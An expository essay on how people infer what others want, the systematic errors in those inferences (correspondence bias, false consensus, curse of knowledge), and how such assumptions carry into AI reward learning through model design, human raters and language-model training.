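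- One puppet could easily make a toy play music and another had struggled with it. When both refused to help somebody with the toy, two-year-olds thought the less able puppet was nicer.

The third experiment comes closest to distinguishing a desire from a mistake. The children could have decided that the puppet wanted a nasty fruit, but they attributed its choice to ignorance.

Babies who have watched a figure hop over a barrier look longer if it keeps hopping after the barrier is removed, as if they expected it to take the direct route. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that babies may expect only short or simple paths, without any general idea of cost. Liu and Spelke (2016) also leave open where this ability comes from.

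### Four assumptions that select an explanation

The student's walk has as many absurd explanations as any other behaviour. Observers use four assumptions to dismiss these explanations, and the first table shows how much each assumption contributes.

*People act efficiently to get what they want.* This assumption rules out students who seek out whatever they like least. If the observer also considered them, each student in the table would have a mirror image, with every value and cost reversed, who takes the same walk. The 90% would drop to 45%, and the other 45% would go to a student who likes Mexican food least. The assumption also rules out the indifferent planner, which does the same thing whatever the person wants.

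*People want ordinary things.* Assuming that people act efficiently doesn't rule out the greedy explanation, because an agent who wants exactly what it does is perfectly efficient. A student who wanted only to take this particular walk, including the turn, would have taken it with a probability close to 1, compared with 0.78 for the student who wanted Mexican food. The greedy explanation therefore fits better, and the observer has to reject it on the grounds that people want lunch rather than sequences of steps. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that people's tastes overlap a good deal, and that observers assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. When that default fails, observers turn to other explanations, such as a love of walking.

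*Actions take other people roughly as much effort as they take us.* A student who doesn't care where he eats and doesn't mind walking has an even chance of going round the building and an even chance of coming back, so he would take the observed walk 25% of the time. Assuming that people act efficiently doesn't rule out this version of the indifferent explanation, but the figure drops to 1.4% if walking tires him as much as it would tire the observer. The effort of walking also helps the observer interpret the walks of students who do have a favourite. If walking took no effort, the calculation in the table would make Korean food the student's most likely favourite, at 57%, because a student who preferred it might as well have looked round the building first.

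*People believe what they have seen.* Suppose a student likes Lebanese food best and Mexican food least. He goes round the building expecting the Lebanese truck, finds it, and mistakes it for the Mexican one. He has ordinary wants, acts efficiently, and minds walking the usual amount. This explanation fits the behaviour exactly as well as the one in the top row, because his false belief reverses the two trucks much as a perverse planner would. Observers rule it out only because they assume he could see which truck was in front of him.

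These are defaults, not strict rules. Ben's friend set aside the last one to explain why Ben, who hates anchovies, picked up a can of them. The friend could do this because he knew something else about Ben.

A preference for simplicity also helps people settle on one explanation. Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that an observer can always improve the fit by adding more stops along the way. Their model of the aliens' routes gives complicated goals a lower starting probability, so it infers an extra stop only when the detour is large or keeps recurring. Simplicity can be used to choose between goals here because the model already specifies how the alien plans. It is much harder to use simplicity to choose between different ways of planning.

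The experiments also narrowed the possible explanations in advance, because participants knew that the student was looking for lunch, that the aliens had goals, and which items were sweets. The results are therefore better evidence of how people apply their assumptions than of whether strangers would arrive at the same assumptions without a cover story.

### The argument for borrowing them

Armstrong's proposal to extract people's shared assumptions and give them to a machine depends on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

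1. People often agree about what others want.
2. Behaviour and a preference for simplicity cannot by themselves produce this agreement.
3. So people must share some further assumptions.
4. So a machine that had those assumptions would reach the same answers.

The first premise can safely be assumed for choices of lunch or sweets. It is weaker when people have to judge whether someone wanted something or gave in to temptation, which is where reward learning most needs help. In the doughnut experiment by Evans and colleagues, the judges split almost evenly over what the diner preferred.

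The second premise is only partly proved. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, but their argument that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem relies partly on a conjecture. Baker and colleagues, working in psychology, similarly concluded that inferring mental states from actions requires strong prior knowledge. Even if the simplest description of a person contained the right wants, nobody could find it by watching a triangle cross a screen for a few seconds, so simplicity wouldn't explain why observers agree so quickly.

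The third step follows if "assumption" is broad enough to include any habit of judgement, even a rule such as "he wants what he walks towards". But the fourth step depends heavily on what kind of assumption people share. A short program might be enough if they share something like the four assumptions above, but if they rely on hundreds of small rules, a machine would need all of them and might still fail in a situation that none of them covers. In the food-truck study, the movement rule matched judgements of belief as well as the full model did, so rules can work well. However, the researchers had to fit 10 weights for it in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, where it still did much worse.

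As for the fourth step, programs with the four assumptions already reproduce human judgements fairly well in small artificial worlds. Until recently, researchers had to write each of these worlds by hand, including the list of things the agent might want. Two systems from 2025 use a language model for much of this work.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn an experiment's instructions and pictures into a formal description of the world and the agent. A separate program then does the inverse planning. On the food trucks, the system's judgments correlated with human ratings at 0.75 for desires and 0.80 for beliefs, close to the hand-built model on beliefs but not on desires. When the same language model wrote the description and then judged the student without the separate program, the correlations were 0.19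 and 0.03, though it was a small model even at the time. OpenAI's o3, working alone, did worse than the combined system on the food trucks but about as well on most of a set of puzzles with keys and doors, so stronger models may need the separate program less.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, leave even more to the language model, which proposes what the agent might want and estimates how likely each action would be if the agent wanted that. Bayes' rule then combines the estimates. In one test, an agent went to look at a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and returned to a Chinese one, ignoring an open Mexican one. The system gave a 48% probability that the agent liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The same language model gave that ranking 1% when asked directly.

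The two designs get their assumptions from different places. In the first, researchers programmed in the assumption that people act efficiently, and a language model supplied the wants worth considering. The second also uses the language model, instead of an explicit planner, to predict what someone with a given want would do. This makes the system more flexible, but its assumptions about how people act are harder to identify.

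### Matching people's judgements and being right

None of these experiments could check whether the observers were right about the student, because he is a triangle on a screen with no real food preferences. Ying and colleagues say that such tasks have no true answer, so they score their system by how closely it matches human ratings. Gelpí and colleagues compare theirs with an ideal Bayesian observer, but that observer has the same assumptions built in.

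A correlation of 0.91 means the model judges the student much as people do. If people share a mistaken assumption, a model that copies it will score higher than one that corrects it. Correlation also ignores scale, so the judgments of observers who were far too confident could correlate perfectly with those of a properly cautious model. To measure accuracy, researchers would need real students whose tastes they had established independently.

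We have some reason to expect observers to do well at this task. Baker and colleagues point out that people and their ancestors have been walking towards food for a very long time, so they may well do it efficiently. If they do, observers who assume efficiency will usually be right. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues go further and call everyday psychology right at its core, since we understand each other more often than not, though they don't measure how often. They also say that their theory describes how people think others choose, not how others actually choose. The assumption about costs is an obvious weak point. Someone who finds helping easy may think another person unkind for refusing, when helping would have been much harder for that person.

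Reward learning has to deal with smokers and hyperbolic discounters as well as people walking to lunch. Baker and colleagues suspect that observers assume efficient planning even in areas where people plan badly. Their evidence is that experiments in which people fail to choose what is best for them so often surprise observers, who would find the results obvious if they already expected such failures.

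## Systematic errors in how people explain each other

If observers assume good planning where people plan badly, as Baker and colleagues suspect, a machine that borrows the observers' assumptions will make the same mistake. Psychologists have documented several other ways people seem to misread each other, though they disagree about which of these are errors. Someone can reason well from poor information and still reach a false conclusion. Whether the observers reasoned well matters less in reward learning than in psychology, because a learner that copies careful observers who underestimate the force of a manager's orders still has a misspecified human model and will misjudge what the employee wants.

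### An essay about Castro

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. The exam question either let the writer pick a side or assigned one. The students estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

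| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question fixed the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The students did allow for the exam question, but half the difference remained. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) treats this as a breach of the *discounting principle*, the rule that observers should not attribute to someone's character what the situation already explains.

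Jones and Harris considered whether some students might have overlooked the instructions or doubted that any exam would ask such a question. In a second experiment, the writer belonged to a debating team whose adviser picked the side to argue, and observers still inferred an attitude from the essay. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* describes a later replication with essays on affirmative action, in which the side the essay took moved the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations when the writer had a choice and by 0.84 when the writer had none.

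The largest test is in *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments with samples from many countries. About 7,200 people read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the writer hadn't chosen the position. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, they rated the writer at 11.0 after the essay in favour and 4.5 after the essay against. The difference was statistically significant in every sample. People clearly infer a writer's views from an assigned essay, but the replication doesn't show whether they are wrong to.

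### How much an order explains

Suppose an observer thinks at first that the writer is equally likely to agree or disagree with the essay. Everybody who agrees will write it when told to, and so will a share c of those who disagree. Bayes' rule gives

P(writer agrees | essay) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × c) = 1 / (1 + c)

If 95% of those who disagree would comply, the probability that the writer agrees rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. An observer who thinks that 50% would comply reaches 0.67. The probability stays at 0.5 only if everyone would comply, so otherwise it is a mistake to ignore the essay completely.

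Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that psychologists have been comparing people with the wrong standard for decades. Their own standard adds the pressure of the situation, s, to the person's disposition, d:

log [P(act) / P(don't act)] = s + d

This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula for two options. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar. Half of all visitors would give without any pressure, so the average d is 0. A donation made without pressure raises the estimate of this visitor's d to 0.39. If an attendant had just pleaded that the museum might close (s = 3), the estimate rises only to 0.08, and if the situation discouraged giving (s = −3), it rises to 0.75. Pressure to act makes the act weaker evidence of character, but the act is still some evidence as long as a few people would resist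 the pressure.

The same formula accounts for two findings that don't fit a general habit of attributing behaviour to character. In 1982, Quattrone told readers what the writer of an essay on marijuana already believed, and asked how much pressure the experimenters had put on the writer. Readers inferred some pressure towards the essay's position even when the writer's own opinion explained that position. In 1971, Jones and colleagues found that a weak essay in favour of legalising marijuana, written on instruction, made readers think the writer opposed legalisation. Walker and colleagues compare this to a lukewarm letter of recommendation.

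Whether observers infer too much about the writer of an assigned essay depends on how many people would comply with the assignment. Walker and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which participants expected 85% compliance with an instruction to write an essay, and a 1980 experiment in which about 67% of students wrote in favour of a controversial university policy when told to. If these rates applied to people who disagreed with the essay, the correct probability that the writer agreed with it would be 0.60. The participants' assumption would give 0.54, so they would infer too little about the writer. However, the two experiments used different essays, and a student who refuses to answer an exam question has more to lose.

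The size of the Duke students' inference is harder to defend. If 59.6 and 17.4 are their ratings of a definite supporter and a definite opponent of Castro, then a rating of 44.1 amounts to a 63% chance that the writer was a supporter, and 22.9 to a 13% chance. Bayes' rule gives both probabilities only if the students believed that about a third of writers supported Castro and that only 29% of people would argue against their own view in an exam.

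Walker and colleagues reproduce the pattern of ratings with what looks like a much stronger order, one that 88% of writers with no view of their own would obey. But they also assume that attitudes vary widely, so many writers in their model feel strongly enough to refuse. Only about half of the writers who disagree with the essay comply, which brings the model close to the observer who reaches 0.67. About 74% of all writers comply, which is believable. The students' ratings could therefore be reasonable if enough people hold strong views about Castro, but nobody measured how many do, and there was no real writer whose attitude could settle the question.

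Walker and colleagues don't claim a precise fit. They also concede that a model in which observers systematically underestimate situations would only restate the old bias in terms of probability. To avoid this, Walker and Vul (2021) asked one group how many throwers would land a coin in containers of various sizes, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. They used the answers to predict how a second group would rate the skill of somebody who hit or missed, and the predictions held. This shows that people's judgements of skill are consistent with other people's judgements of difficulty, but both groups could still be wrong about how hard the throws are.

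In some cases, the effect of the situation is known. *Inflated Applicants*, a paper on attribution errors by professionals who evaluate performance, gives the example of a skating judge who always awards exactly 0.2 points too much. Anyone who knows this can subtract 0.2 from the score. An observer who doesn't can't blame uncertainty about whether the judge's leniency affected the score.

### Several causes under one name

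Gilbert and Malone argue that correspondence bias is four different problems with no single explanation. An observer may not know about the situational pressure on a person, or may know about it and misjudge how people respond to it. The pressure may also change how the observer interprets the behaviour. Or the observer may start with a judgement of character and then correct too little for the pressure.

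Snyder and Frankel's 1976 experiment shows how a situation can change what observers think they see. Observers watched a woman in an interview, and those who believed she was talking about sex thought she was a more anxious person than those who believed she was talking about politics, although her visible behaviour was the same. If observers had simply allowed for the embarrassing topic, they would have judged her less anxious. The psychologist Yaacov Trope proposed that the topic led them to see ambiguous movements as signs of anxiety.

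Some indirect evidence also suggests that people misjudge how others respond to pressure. Ross argued in 1977 that experiments such as Milgram's on obedience interest us because we underestimate how powerful situations are, and so don't expect the results. This is suggestive, but people remember surprising experiments better than unsurprising ones.

A reward learner that underestimated pressure would become more wrong as it collected more data. Suppose an employee stays late whenever the manager says so, and the learner starts with a 50% probability that the employee likes working late. If 95% of people who dislike it would stay on any given evening, five late evenings should raise this probability to 56%. A learner that assumes only 50% would stay reaches 97%, and might start volunteering the employee for overtime. Both figures depend on the evenings being independent, and would be lower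 if each person either always obeyed or never did.

### Expecting others to be like oneself

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, found that people overestimate how common their own choices are. They gave each of 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions, then asked what the student would do and how many of their peers would do the same. On average, students who chose the first action thought that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while those who chose the second thought that 48.5% would choose the first. Klein and colleagues repeated two of the stories with over 7,000 people each. The corresponding estimates were 69.2% and 43.4% for a story set in a supermarket, and 72.5% and 48.8% for one about a traffic ticket.

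The two groups can't both be right, but neither necessarily reasoned badly. Dawes (1999) points out that one person's choice is evidence of how common that choice is, and that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect only when the person is oneself. Suppose you have no idea what share of people would choose the first action, so every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After one observation, your best estimate is two thirds if the person chose the first action and one third if they chose the second. The estimates of two people whose only evidence was their own opposite choices should therefore differ by 33 percentage points, which is more than the actual gaps of 17, 26 and 24.

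This defence weakens quickly as people learn about others. If two people who made opposite choices have seen the same n others choose, their estimates should differ by only 1/(n + 3). With ten others, that is 8 percentage points. A gap of 26 points is reasonable only if they have each seen about one other person choose. That may be a fair assumption for an invented story about a supermarket, but people usually know more about their colleagues or friends.

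The effect also persists when people can win more money by guessing accurately. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study by Mullen of game-show contestants who had to guess how many audience members knew the answer to a question. Contestants who had known the answer guessed too high, especially when few others knew it.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people picture the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect for questions that people can interpret in different ways. Someone who thinks most people would enjoy a day outdoors may be picturing a picnic, while someone who disagrees is picturing a wet hike.

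A reward learner would inherit this error mainly through its prior. Suppose two observers give prior probabilities of 69% and 43% that a colleague prefers cake to fruit, because the first likes cake and the second doesn't. Both assume that β = 1 and that one dessert is worth 1 more than the other to the colleague. After they see the colleague take cake three times, their estimates rise to 98% and 94%. With a correct human model, evidence gradually corrects the prior. But behaviour can't show whether the colleague wanted the cake or had a lapse, so the observer's own tastes may decide how that question is answered.

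Ross and colleagues also found that people thought choices unlike their own revealed more about the chooser's character, which could make projection worse. An observer who never eats cake may therefore see a single slice as a sign of gluttony, while a cake lover would hardly notice it.

### Knowing too much

People also find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict what somebody else will do. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and somebody moves it while she is away. Participants estimated where she would look first when she came back. Those who knew the violin was now in the red container gave a lower probability that she would look in the blue one than those who knew only that it had moved.

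Dawes's argument doesn't justify this *curse of knowledge*. What we know is often a fair guide to what others know, but the participants didn't need that guide because they had read exactly what Vicki saw. The effect seems to be small, though. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven large experiments and found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large as first reported. They calculate that the original study had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, and suggest that psychologists may need to reconsider how much the bias matters in everyday life.

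Even a modest error can change a decision when two options are close in value. In the example of the two cafés, the person's belief that café B was open, multiplied by B's value to them, came to 2, so a belief of 50% meant a value of 4. If an observer knows B is open and lets this raise their estimate of the person's belief to 75%, they will infer a value of only 2.7. A helper relying on that figure would take the person to the third café, which was worth 3, instead of B.

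### Risky bets and secret knowledge

*You must know something I don't* (Richardson and Jara-Ettinger, 2019) studied what people infer from behaviour that looks irrational. Participants made 14 choices between a guaranteed prize of 3 tokens and a prize of 4 tokens hidden in one of several boxes. There were between 2 and 80 boxes, so somebody who was guessing would always do better on average by taking the guaranteed prize. Before choosing, 80 of the 120 participants saw which box a stranger had picked. The stranger always chose a box over the guaranteed prize, and the instructions said that this person either knew what was in the boxes or was just betting.

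Participants who saw the stranger's pick in advance copied it in about a third of their choices. When the number of boxes grew from trial to trial, they copied more and more often. Another 40 participants saw the pick only after making their own choice, and they took the safe prize 92% of the time. In a second experiment, the stranger switched to the safe prize partway through, and participants switched too, choosing it over 95% of the time from then on.

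Richardson and Jara-Ettinger conclude that people readily accept that others have different tastes, but not that they have wildly different attitudes to risk. When a bet looks absurd, people assume the bettor has private information that makes it rational.

Other results fit this less well. Participants rated the likelihood that the stranger had known the contents at between 5.4 and 6.0 on a nine-point scale, only a little above the middle. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, those who saw the most extreme bets first didn't report becoming suspicious any earlier than the rest.

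Participants in this experiment could also reasonably suspect that the stranger had private knowledge. Suppose a participant started out thinking the stranger was equally likely to know or to be guessing. A stranger who knew would always take the larger prize, while people without information took a risky bet about 8% of the time. A single risky bet should therefore raise the probability that the stranger knew to 92%. Copying would win 3.7 tokens on average, compared with 3 for the safe prize. By this calculation, participants copied the stranger too rarely.

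The assumption is more dangerous where nobody has any private knowledge. A learner that always explained strange bets this way would infer that a gambling addict who stakes the rent has a good tip. It would correctly infer that the gambler wants money, but it might then help place the bet. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger doubt that people would make this mistake about gambling addicts or reckless teenagers, because we know other things about them. A learner that borrowed the general assumption would also need to learn when people drop it.

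### Harm that nobody wanted

Judgements of intention depend partly on whether the result was good or bad. In 2003, Joshua Knobe asked people about somebody who carries out a plan knowing that it will have a side effect, but not caring about that effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82% said the person caused it intentionally. When it was helpful, only 23% did. Klein and colleagues repeated this with about 8,000 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how intentional the side effect was. The average ratings were 5.3 for the harmful effect and 2.2 for the helpful one.

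A learner that took "intentional" to mean "wanted" would infer that the person wanted the harm but not the benefit, although the person was indifferent to both. The judgement makes more sense as a statement about how much the person cares. Most people would change a plan to avoid harming others, so anyone who carries on must care less than most. Carrying on with a plan that happens to help others doesn't show this, since almost everybody would do the same. The observers may therefore have noticed something true about the person's values, and the error would come from how the learner interpreted their answers.

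### Other cultures, and oneself

Miyamoto and Kitayama found in 2002 that habits of explanation differ between cultures, as Miller had found with Americans and Indians. American students who read essays on the death penalty rated two writers, whose positions had been assigned, 7.5 points apart on the 15-point scale, while Japanese students rated them only 2.3 points apart. Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment, among others. They split their samples by how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the country was, and found practically the same effect in both groups, at 1.81 and 1.84 standard deviations.

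This comparison doesn't rule out a difference between Japan and the United States, because it pools many countries. Miyamoto and Kitayama responded with a commentary, listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*, whose title calls the cultural differences "systematic and multifaceted". Still, the large replication makes it unlikely that correspondence bias is mainly a Western habit.

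People may differ more over which actions count as choices. In 2010, Savani and colleagues asked people to recall things they had done and say whether each was a choice. For actions that concerned only themselves, Americans said yes 83% of the time and Indians 61%. In the replication, 122 people tested at Indian universities said yes 63% of the time, compared with 74% for university samples from all countries. The replication did not confirm the study's main claim, that Indians are less likely to see an action as a choice when it concerns only themselves than when it involves other people. But if the overall gap between Indians and others is real, it matters for reward learning, because an action that wasn't a choice is poor evidence of what somebody wants.

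Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found that people do not, in general, attribute their own behaviour to circumstances and other people's to character, as psychologists had long supposed. A learner therefore can't count on correcting observers' judgements by asking people to explain themselves. There is better evidence that people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 69 studies that found this tendency to be moderate and to depend on conditions. People's own explanations are therefore least trustworthy when something has gone wrong, which is when a learner most needs to know whether the person made a mistake.

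### Which errors average out

Averaging many observers' estimates cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. If each estimate is the truth plus a shared error b plus an individual error, the average of n observers tends towards the truth plus b as n grows.

The Castro experiment contains both kinds of error. The exam question had forced the writer to favour Castro, and the ten students who read the essay disagreed widely about the writer's real attitude, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Some seem to have taken the essay at face value, and others to have ignored it. With a thousand students, the random error in the average would have been only 0.4 points. But if every writer would have obeyed the exam question, the best guess would have been the average student's attitude. The students' own attitudes averaged 32.2, but they put the writer at 44.1, and asking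 more students would not have closed this 12-point gap.

Projection falls in between. Among those ten students, the correlation between their own attitude and the one they attributed to the writer was 0.50, though with so few people this could be chance. When observers with opposite views each project their own, their errors partly cancel if both views are well represented. In the supermarket story, a panel split evenly between the two actions would estimate on average that 56% of people choose the first. A panel in which 90% of members would choose the first action would estimate 67%, however many members it had.

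Errors shared within a group also limit how much a larger panel improves accuracy. If the errors of any two observers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand observers is only about as accurate as that of five independent ones. Recruiting observers with different backgrounds helps if their errors differ. It might reduce errors about what counts as a choice, but would probably do little to reduce correspondence bias, which Klein and colleagues found at nearly the same strength in both groups of countries.

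## How human assumptions about people enter AI systems

People's assumptions about each other, including any errors in them, can enter an AI system in three ways. Designers can build them into the system's model of humans. Raters can reward the system for interpreting people the way the raters do. A language model can learn them from human-written text. Researchers have studied the third route far more than the other two.

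### Assumptions that designers write in

A designer who allows only positive values of β, or assumes that walking is tiring, writes folk psychology into the program. These assumptions are at least easy to find later.

Designers also shape the result by what they leave out. Most reward models for chatbots use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the standard version treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. In the paper's example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would suggest that it was because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but the standard model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

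Wojtowicz and colleagues took the missing assumption from a language model. The model wrote reasons for choosing each of two options, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. A learner that used only these ten dimensions to explain people's choices predicted their other choices better than one that used ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

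Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though. A standard statistical method, which picks the ten dimensions along which the options vary most, did about as well for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. The gain for films may therefore have little to do with humanlike reasons. The researchers also could not check the inferred tastes against true ones. Using a language model this way replaces a handwritten assumption about why people choose with whatever assumption is built into the model.

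### Raters who judge how a system reads someone else

Suppose an employee agrees to work on Saturday by writing "Fine, I'll do it", and an AI assistant has to tell the manager how the employee feels. Raters compare two readings, that the employee is reluctant or happy to help, and 70% prefer the happy one. With β = 1, a reward model scores that reading higher by about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. The assistant learns to give the happy reading, whatever the employee really felt.

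Unlike the raters in the software example, these raters see everything the assistant saw, and misread the employee anyway.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how well outsiders identify the emotions people express in social media posts. They collected 729 posts from 123 people, who said which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Six other people then labelled each post, three of whom shared the writer's age group, gender and race. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled each post. The figures below are averages over the emotions.

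| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's emotions they found |
|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| People unlike the author | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

The long list of emotions makes the scores look worse, since a reader who chose sadness where the author chose grief was counted as wrong. Authors may also misreport their own feelings. But the models found far more of the reported emotions than people did, and their labels were right just as often. If developers trained such a model to satisfy raters like these, the raters would mark down some of its correct readings. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the labels, so they didn't measure how much damage this would do. They also studied emotions, which are not the same as wants.

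People can also prefer one description of their own tastes to another that is just as accurate. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, one group could confirm or remove the system's guesses about why they had chosen each film. This feedback didn't improve the system's predictions, but participants clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that used it.

A benchmark can bring human assumptions into an AI system, just as a panel of raters can. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how closely language models agree with people about responsibility and blame, taking account of factors such as intention and foreknowledge. This is a sensible way to test whether a model judges as people do, but a developer who trained a model to score higher on the benchmark would also reward it for copying people's shared errors.

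### Predicting gambles and interpreting choices

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with how people choose and with how people interpret each other's choices.

For the first comparison, Liu and colleagues used a large set of choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payout over many repetitions, which is $5 for both of these. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They left out problems that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback. For the remaining 9,831, they asked five models which gamble a person would choose.

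For the second, the researchers used the 47 choices of sweets or electric shocks from the experiment by Jern and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 at once, so they had each model compare the choices in 1,081 pairs and turned the results into a ranking.

The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

| | Predicted gambles and expected value | Predicted gambles and people's choices | Ranking of sweets and people's ranking | Ranking of shocks and people's ranking |
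|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. Based on the average errors that Liu and colleagues report, GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value about 97% of the time, whereas people favoured it about 74% of the time.

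Reasoning step by step made GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of people's choices more rational but hardly more accurate. When the model answered immediately, its predictions correlated at 0.41 with expected value and 0.60 with people's actual choices. With reasoning, the correlation with expected value rose to 0.93, but the correlation with people's choices rose only to 0.64. The immediate answers weren't especially humanlike either, and the best explanation the researchers found for them was that the model sometimes ignored the probabilities.

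Together, the two experiments show that the models matched how people interpret each other but not how they act. A developer who asked human judges whether GPT-4o interpreted other people sensibly would get a very reassuring answer. But it also predicts that people will take far fewer bad gambles than they do, so a reward learner that relied on those predictions would have a misspecified human model.

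Suppose such a learner thinks a person is equally likely to want as much money as possible or not to care which gamble they get. The person then takes the worse gamble. If people who want money do this 26% of the time, the probability that this person doesn't care rises to 66%. If the learner thinks they do it only 3% of the time, it will calculate that probability as 94%.

Some evidence weakens the case that the models learned this from people. The instructions described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which strongly encourages calculating expected value. That description was fair, since participants received a tenth of their winnings, and the wording probably doesn't fully explain the result. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead, its predictions followed expected value less closely (0.87) and had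 a correlation of 0.63 with people's real choices. When it was asked to predict the choices of people of various ages and both sexes, the correlation with real choices was at most 0.55.

Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict each other's gambles, but they cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. People therefore seem to err in the same direction as the models, but perhaps by much less. The rankings of sweets and shocks can't show how large people's error is, because an observer who expected much noisier choices could put the cards in nearly the same order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' error may also arise because writers and editors remove mistakes from much of the training text.

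### What newer studies find

These were 2024 models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Most newer studies test models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how the models predict people will choose.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason at length are more rational than models that answer directly, and that they tend to maximise expected gains even without being told to.

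Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found the same tendency behind answers that looked human. They asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but people typically offer only a small amount. The models' answers looked similar. In the main setting, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10.

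The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. Twenty-six models now bid exactly that amount, whereas people might be expected to lower their offers. Asking the models to answer as a human often lowered their bids but mostly left such patterns unchanged. Huang and colleagues took their standard of human behaviour from earlier research, so they didn't compare the models with people who had played these versions.

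In other experiments, stronger models were more like humans in some ways and less like them in others. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. In one pair of questions, the possible final amounts of money are the same. People who have just received $1,000 mostly prefer a certain $500 more to a coin toss for $1,000 more or nothing. But people who have just received $2,000 would mostly rather toss a coin to lose either $1,000 or nothing than lose $500 for certain.

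On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. On ten questions about beliefs, newer models tended to be more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. If a model predicts that people will answer as it does, a reward learner that used its predictions might account for people's dislike of losses but not for their mistakes about probability.

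This seems to conflict with the gambling results, where the more capable models were more rational about a matter of preference. The wording may partly explain the difference. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational, and the instructions about maximising dollars could have had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

The differences in strategic games are harder to describe as too much rationality. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews 15 studies and concludes that models generally play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the theoretical solution than people do. Teo suggests explaining all these differences by assuming that people play the theoretical solution plus a correction for limited computing power, while models playing familiar games omit the correction. One of the clearest results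 in the review contradicts this. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the theoretical solution is never to cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the solution. A learner that expected people to behave like GPT-3.5 might mistake ordinary caution for hostility.

Results so far aren't encouraging for the obvious remedy of training on people's choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested versions of Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues trained on psychology experiments, in a task that involves gathering evidence before a final choice. The Centaur models performed near chance, no better than comparable models without that training, and didn't use the human strategy.

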